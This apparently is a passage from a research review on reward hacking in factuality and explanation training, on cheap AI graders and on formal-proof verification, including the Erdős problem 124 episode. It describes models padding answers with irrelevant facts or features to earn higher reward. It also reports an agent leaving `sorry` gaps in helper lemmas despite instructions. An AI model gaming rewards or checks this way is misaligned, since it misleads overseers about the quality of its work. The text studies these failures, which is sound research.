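Amatya and colleagues describe this as reward hacking because biographies with more filler earned higher rewards. That shows that the reward has a loophole, but not that training taught the model to use it. The filler share did not rise on biographies and rose only slightly on general requests. The measured shares are also probably too high, because when two of the researchers checked a sample by hand, they agreed with only 55% of the relevance filter's decisions to remove a claim, compared with 99% of decisions to keep one.

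The papers disagree most directly about the relevance term, and its small weight may explain how it could help without closing the loophole. It adds at most 0.1, which can decide between two answers with similar factual scores but cannot offset the gain from a large amount of filler. In the chemist example, the full answer would earn 14/21 + 0.1, or 0.77, while the answer about chemistry in general would earn 30/31, or 0.97, without the bonus. In a real case from Amatya and colleagues' run without the relevance term, the model was asked about the garden designer Diego Suarez. It said it had no information and described garden designers in general, which scored 0.93 for precision. A relevant answer with the bonus would need a precision score above 0.83 to beat that, but only about a third of the claims in a typical biography had support. Applying the relevance filter to Chen and colleagues'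 fully trained models would show whether the term removed filler.

The fact-checker may also favour well-known facts. If its search finds no evidence for a true claim, it marks the claim unsupported, as it would a false one. In the hand-checked sample, the checker was correct on 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. When Amatya and colleagues replaced web search with the subject's Wikipedia article, only about two-fifths of the previously supported claims still had support. Training on such verdicts could steer a model away from obscure facts it would otherwise state correctly, though these results don't show whether that happens.

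### An exact measure of padding

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) studies padding in a setting where a program can calculate which statements matter, because relevance is difficult to judge in ordinary prose. In the paper, a model explains why a computer system allowed or blocked a request. The system applies a list of rules to ten features of the request, such as the user's role and whether the data contains passwords. There are only 124,416 possible requests, so a program can find every smallest set of features that settles a decision.

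The exact reward combines the share of cited features that belong to such a set with how completely the explanation covers one set. A weaker reward checks only whether the cited features are enough to settle the decision, so adding irrelevant features to a sufficient explanation doesn't lower its score. One explanation late in training cited eight features when three were enough. It earned 1.00 under the weaker reward and 0.55 under the exact one.

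The researchers trained Qwen3-4B twice with each reward from the same starting point. Its exact score rose from 0.731 to 0.838 and 0.905 with the exact reward, and fell to 0.667 and 0.639 with the weaker reward. The weaker reward was 0.940 at the end of the first run that used it, so the reward curve did not show the decline. With the control runs, this is strong evidence that the weaker reward caused the padding.

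The padded explanations cited more features but used fewer words, so a check on answer length would have missed the padding. In one run, the average number of cited features rose from 6.0 to 7.5 while the average length fell from 65 to 57 words. In the other, the number of features rose from 5.1 to 8.6 while the length fell from 68 to 58 words.

The effect was smaller in ten further comparisons, which used different software and two models. The weaker reward always finished below the exact one, but only by 0.017 to 0.096, compared with about 0.2 originally. Arunkumar and colleagues tested several explanations for the smaller gap, including the number of weights trained and the numerical precision, and none accounted for it.

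Even a score that penalises irrelevant features can fail to detect padding when there are few features to cite. On real access policies that the models had not trained on, a model trained with the weaker reward had the highest combined score, though its lead was within the noise. It cited nearly every feature, which gave it excellent coverage with little loss of precision.

### Cheap graders and longer answers

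An imperfect checker does not always cause padding. In another run, Arunkumar and colleagues had a language model identify the cited features, and the trained model's exact score was 0.865, about the same as with the exact reward. The language model made mistakes, but it usually ranked better explanations above worse ones.

*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues, 2026) found similar robustness in medicine, law and finance. The team trained Qwen3 models with various AI graders, which compared each answer with criteria written for that question, typically 11 to 18. The graders added points for desirable features and subtracted points for harmful ones. Three frontier models then scored the results of the training.

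Grading a thousand medical answers cost $0.45 with Gemma 4 26B, one of the cheap graders, and $133.20 with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the final judges. Across the three fields, an 8-billion-parameter model trained with Gemma as the grader scored on average one point out of 100 below the best result from any grader tried in training. None of the three final judges was used in training, so it is unknown whether they would have produced better models.

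Training with a grader that agreed well with the final judges did not always improve the model. On hard medical questions, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 4 26B agreed with the judges equally well, each with an F1 score of 0.76. But an 8-billion-parameter model scored 0.34 after training with Gemma and 0.08 after training with Qwen3 8B, half its score before training. Plesner and colleagues could not explain why training with Qwen3 8B failed.

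Answers to the law and finance questions also grew longer, whichever grader was used. Their average length rose from about 1,900 tokens in law and 2,400 in finance to about 4,900, close to the limit of 5,000. By the end, 35% to 96% of answers were cut off at the limit, depending on the run. Plesner and colleagues did not test for reward hacking, so the extra length could be useful detail, padding or both.

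General filler should earn fewer points when the criteria are written for each question, because facts about immigration law meet no criterion for a biography of Leon Wildes. But a longer answer has more chances to meet the criteria, and it loses points only if one of them penalises the additions. The final judges used the same criteria, so padding that the criteria don't cover would not show up in their scores. Plesner and colleagues therefore found robustness to mistakes in applying the criteria. This offers little reassurance about a reward that leaves out relevance, since even a perfect fact-checker would have accepted the facts about immigration law.

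### When a weaker claim is the better answer

Suppose a model is 40% sure that the chemist was born in 1931 and 90% sure that she was born in the 1930s. If the right year is worth 1 to the reader, the right decade is worth 0.5 and a wrong answer is worth 0, then giving the year is worth 0.4 on average and giving the decade is worth 0.45, so the model should give the decade. If it were 95% sure of the year, it should give the year, which would be worth 0.95 on average, while the decade would be worth at most 0.5. A reward for precision (the share of claims that are correct) never favours the year, because the decade is always at least as likely to be right.

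In *Only Say What You Know*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) checked the claims in each step of a model's reasoning and labelled the step reliable or unreliable. GPT-5 then rewrote the final answer, removing or softening whatever rested on unreliable steps. Fine-tuning on these examples taught the model to label its own reasoning steps and adjust its answer to match. In a sample of 1,000 answers, the rewriting raised average precision from 67.8% to 79.8%. GPT-5 found that 96% of the rewritten answers added nothing to the original reasoning and answer, so new filler is unlikely to explain the gain.

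The next table compares this method with training a model to refuse whole questions and with reinforcement learning on claim counts. The score combines precision with the number of supported claims, so an answer that leaves out too much scores lower.

| Model | Original | Whole-question refusal | Reinforcement learning | Selective retreat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 65.6 | 30.2 | 65.2 | 69.1 |
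| Qwen3-14B | 67.5 | 44.2 | 69.2 | 73.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.5 | 24.2 | 68.0 | 71.8 |

Selective retreat did best on all three models. But the score gives a vague claim as much credit as an exact one, so we can't tell from it whether the models softened only the claims they were unsure about. The reinforcement learning results are also relevant to the failed reproduction, because Luo and colleagues based that comparison on Chen and colleagues' work. Reinforcement learning helped the Llama model considerably but didn't help Qwen3-8B, so the benefit may depend on the starting model.

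Conformal factuality, which Christopher Mohri and Tatsunori Hashimoto proposed in 2024, adds a statistical guarantee to this kind of retreat. Suppose a system gives every claim a confidence score, and people check all the claims in its answers to 99 questions. For each question, they record the highest score the system gave to a false claim. They sort these 99 scores from lowest to highest and use the 90th as a cutoff. If the system then answers a new question of the same kind and removes every claim at or below the cutoff, there is at least a 90% chance that no false claims remain. The system can also replace a doubtful claim with a less specific one.

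The guarantee covers whether the claims are true but not whether they are useful, so an empty answer satisfies it. A fair evaluation therefore also has to report how much of the answer remains. The procedure involves no training, but if a training run rewarded claims for clearing the cutoff, the model could again get more reward by making safer claims. The guarantee might also stop holding, because the cutoff was set using answers written before that training.

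## Erdős problem 124 and the statements AI systems prove

In late November 2025 Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic, solved a problem that a website of Paul Erdős's problems listed as open. Lean accepted the proof, which was correct. But the problem on the website was easier than the one Erdős and three co-authors had published in 1996.

### Two versions of the problem

Both versions start with a set of different whole numbers, called bases, each at least 3. For each base d, calculate 1/(d − 1), and suppose that these fractions add up to at least 1. The bases 3, 4 and 7 qualify, since 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. Now pool all the powers of the bases, including a separate 1 for each base:

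1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16, 27, 49, 64, 81, …

In the easier version, the question is whether every sufficiently large whole number is a sum of entries from this pool, with each entry used at most once. For example, 14 = 7 + 4 + 3.

*Complete sequences of sets of integer powers* (Burr, Erdős and colleagues, 1996) contains the harder version, which leaves out the smallest powers. Without the 1s, the pool starts 3, 4, 7, 9, 16, and no sum equals 1, 2, 5 or 6. The conjecture is that only finitely many numbers can't be formed as sums, whether one removes just the 1s or every power below some fixed exponent. The bases must have no common factor, because otherwise every sum would be a multiple of that factor.

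The easier version follows from a known result, Brown's criterion. Suppose an infinite list of positive whole numbers starts with 1, and each later entry is at most 1 more than the sum of the entries before it. Then every positive whole number is a sum of distinct entries. If the entries so far can make every number from 0 to their sum S, then adding the next entry s makes every number from s to S + s. Since s is at most S + 1, the two ranges together cover every number from 0 to S + s.

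The pool meets this condition. If s is the next entry, then for each base d, the powers of d already listed add up to at least (s − 1)/(d − 1), by the geometric series formula. The fractions 1/(d − 1) add up to at least 1, so the total over all the bases is at least s − 1. So s is at most 1 more than the sum so far. Without the 1s, the argument fails at the first entry, and the hard part is showing that later powers eventually fill the gaps.

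### A faithful statement of a weaker problem

Boris Alexeev, a mathematician at Harmonic, ran Aristotle on a Lean statement from Formal Conjectures, a collection maintained by Google DeepMind. Mindplex's *Harmonic's AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes Alexeev's view that the statement faithfully formalized the conjecture posted online, or a stronger version of it. Firsching, Lezeau and colleagues (2026) report in *Formal Conjectures* that the statement at first contained an unintended extra hypothesis, but that Aristotle's proof didn't use it.

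Terence Tao explained the history in a post reproduced on Hacker News. Erdős stated the problem in three papers but omitted a key hypothesis in two of them, which made it a consequence of Brown's criterion. Nobody noticed until Aristotle found a proof of this "weaker version of the problem" within hours. The omitted hypothesis banned small powers from the sums, so dropping it allowed more sums and made the problem easier, although omitting a hypothesis usually makes a theorem stronger.

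Alexeev's and Tao's claims are compatible, because Alexeev was comparing the Lean statement with the website and Tao was comparing the easier problem with the original one. Alexeev also agreed that the 1996 conjecture was still open, and wrote that Aristotle had solved "a" version but not "the" version. As of May 2026, Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 124* gave both versions in Lean, and credited Alexeev and Aristotle with solving the easier one and nobody with solving the harder one.

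Thomas Bloom, who runs the website, commented in *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (2025), a Lean discussion thread started by Anh Nguyễn. Bloom put the solved problem at the level of a mathematics competition and doubted that anyone had thought about it seriously. Erdős had posed the easier version alone, in two fairly obscure problem collections from 1997. Bloom speculated that Erdős might have had the harder version in mind and written it down wrongly.

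### Selection among many problems

Unlike some provers, which rewrite the theorem, Aristotle proved the statement it was given. Checking the formal statement against the English text would have found little wrong, because the English already contained the fault. The episode is therefore no evidence that training had taught Aristotle to prefer easy statements.

Selection is a more likely explanation. If a team runs a prover on a long list of open problems and announces the ones it proves, problems that are easy by accident will be over-represented in the announcements. Bloom expected that Alexeev was trying "at least quite a few" problems, though Nguyễn's thread gives no count of the failures.

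Suppose a list contains 1,000 statements, of which 30 are much easier than their authors intended. The table compares two invented provers.

| Statements | Number | Proved by weaker prover | Proved by stronger prover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier than intended | 30 | 20 | 30 |
| As intended | 970 | 10 | 570 |
| Total | 1,000 | 30 | 600 |

Only 3% of the statements are too easy, but they make up two-thirds of the weaker prover's successes and 5% of the stronger prover's. The effect is therefore greatest when a prover can solve very few of the problems as intended, as was the case with open problems in 2025.

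Neither prover is trained in this example. Drift would change one model's answers to the same problems, whereas selection makes the problems a team announces differ from the ones it tries. Publishing every attempt would correct for selection but would not stop drift. Selection could lead to drift if a developer trained the weaker prover on its own accepted proofs, because two-thirds of those proofs would be of statements that were too easy.

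The 3% figure is realistic for at least one collection. Firsching and colleagues audited 100 statements, mostly of solved problems and simple test results, and found 14 that were unfaithful. Of these, three were weaker than intended, four were unprovable, and seven were at least as hard as intended. The team also runs provers across the whole collection, and the resulting proofs and disproofs mainly expose faulty statements, so an unexpected success is a good reason to reread the problem.

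### What happened to 700 open problems

Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, reported their failures as well as their successes. In December 2025 they ran Aletheia, a research agent built on Google's Gemini Deep Think, on the 700 Erdős problems that Bloom's website then listed as open. Aletheia wrote its solutions in ordinary prose, and its own checking step kept 212 of them. Mathematicians could reach a clear verdict on 200:

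| Verdict | Solutions |
|---|---|
| Wrong | 137 |
| Correct, but for an unintended reading of the problem | 50 |
| Correct for the intended problem | 13 |

Of the 63 correct solutions, 79% solved a version of the problem that Erdős probably didn't intend. Some problem statements contained copying errors or omissions, on the website or in Erdős's own papers. More often, Aletheia interpreted a technical term in a valid but unintended sense, because its instructions didn't include the website's conventions.

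A problem written in prose gives a model more freedom than a fixed Lean statement because the model can choose among possible readings. Training could teach it to choose the easiest one to prove. Feng and colleagues did not compare Aletheia with the same model before training, so their figures cannot show whether this happened.

Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, used fixed Lean statements instead. Their agent, AlphaProof Nexus, tried 353 Erdős problems and proved nine, and experts checked each of the nine statements against the original conjecture. The word "density" was ambiguous in two of the problems. After the agent proved them under one meaning, the problems were reworded to specify another, and the agent solved the corrected versions too.

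Solving an easier version can also be a useful step toward the intended problem. The same agent took a problem from Ben Green's list of open questions and solved it for real-valued functions, but Green had meant complex-valued ones. A numerical search then found a candidate counterexample to the complex version, and the agent proved that it worked.

### Standards for a claimed proof

A month after the announcement about problem 124, Rute (2025) argued in *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems* that the Lean community had no clear guidance for people who claim to have settled an open problem. Rute mainly proposed that someone other than the claimant write a public challenge file for each problem, containing the theorem with `sorry` in place of the proof. A program such as Comparator or SafeVerify would then check the submitted proof against this file, so the claimant couldn't quietly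 change the theorem.

The claimant must also list the axioms behind the proof. Firsching and colleagues allow only Lean's three standard axioms, which excludes `sorry` and a shortcut that accepts the results of compiled code without checking them step by step. Harmonic used that shortcut in its proofs for the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, and Kim Morrison had to review each use by hand before concluding that they were sound. Rute would sometimes accept an earlier theorem as an extra axiom if it were too hard to formalise, but warned that each such axiom makes a proof "twice as hard to trust".

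Checking the finished file matters because agents leave gaps as they work. Tsoukalas and colleagues found that in failed attempts their agent often restated the theorem as a helper lemma and ended that lemma in `sorry`, even when told not to. The final check rejects such a file, so the agent gained nothing by doing this, but a reward for partial progress could have encouraged it.

Definitions need a separate review. If a file defines "prime" wrongly, a theorem about primes can look right but mean something else. Formal Conjectures therefore includes 2,144 small test statements, most of them with proofs, to check its definitions. Tsoukalas and colleagues also tested definitions when their agent worked on 492 conjectures about integer sequences, which a language model had translated into Lean. Before attempting a conjecture, the agent had to prove that the formal definition gave the right first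 few terms. These tests catch many errors, but a wrong definition can still agree with the right one on every case tested.

Developers have since built some of these checks into their tools. *Eureka* (2026), a public service that searches for Lean proofs, runs Comparator before returning a result, and Lean's own leaderboard for AI systems accepts only solutions that pass Comparator.

Fixing the list of problems in advance helps reduce selection bias. In Nguyễn's thread, Joseph Myers suggested testing each system on everything in Formal Conjectures as of a given date and reporting all successes, failures and faulty statements. Firsching and colleagues have since frozen a set of 100 open problems for this kind of test. Epoch AI chose 68 Erdős conjectures whose solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal, which should exclude easy problems that had been overlooked. AI wrote 18 of the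 Lean statements, and Epoch AI warns that some may contain errors.

### What people still have to decide

The proof of problem 124 would have passed all of these checks, because the Lean statement matched the website and the proof was sound. Someone had to compare the website with the 1996 paper and decide which version mattered.

That decision can be difficult even for experts. Feng and colleagues describe a correct, non-trivial solution to problem 75, which the website had copied accurately from a paper by Erdős. Outside experts told them that Erdős's wording was flawed and that he had meant something else. Mathematicians noticed that the original wording of problem 728 allowed trivial solutions, and the AI-generated proof addressed a stronger version that they believed was intended.

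People also have to find out whether a problem is still open. Feng and colleagues spent longer searching the literature and checking each problem's intended meaning than on any other step. During this work, their count of apparently new solutions fell from nine to five. Lean cannot help with the literature search, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on whether someone has already published it.

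A famous conjecture has a public statement that many people can inspect. Timothy Chow pointed out in Rute's thread that a Lean proof of an ordinary lemma in a new paper is much harder to check. A referee would have to establish that the formal and written versions of the lemma match, usually without a trusted challenge file.

### Forced blowup in the Navier–Stokes equations

In September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can produce infinite speeds in a finite time, called blowup, under a smooth outside force. The official statement of the Millennium Prize problem lists four alternatives, and *AI and Human Approaches to Mathematical Problem Solving* (2026) notes that the result settles only the version with a force, which covers two of them. The Lean theorem was the one already in Formal Conjectures, with only technical changes. Blowup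 with no outside force is a stronger claim, because zero is a smooth force and so unforced blowup implies forced blowup, but not the reverse. The official problem explicitly includes the forced version, whereas the easier version of problem 124 was a slip.
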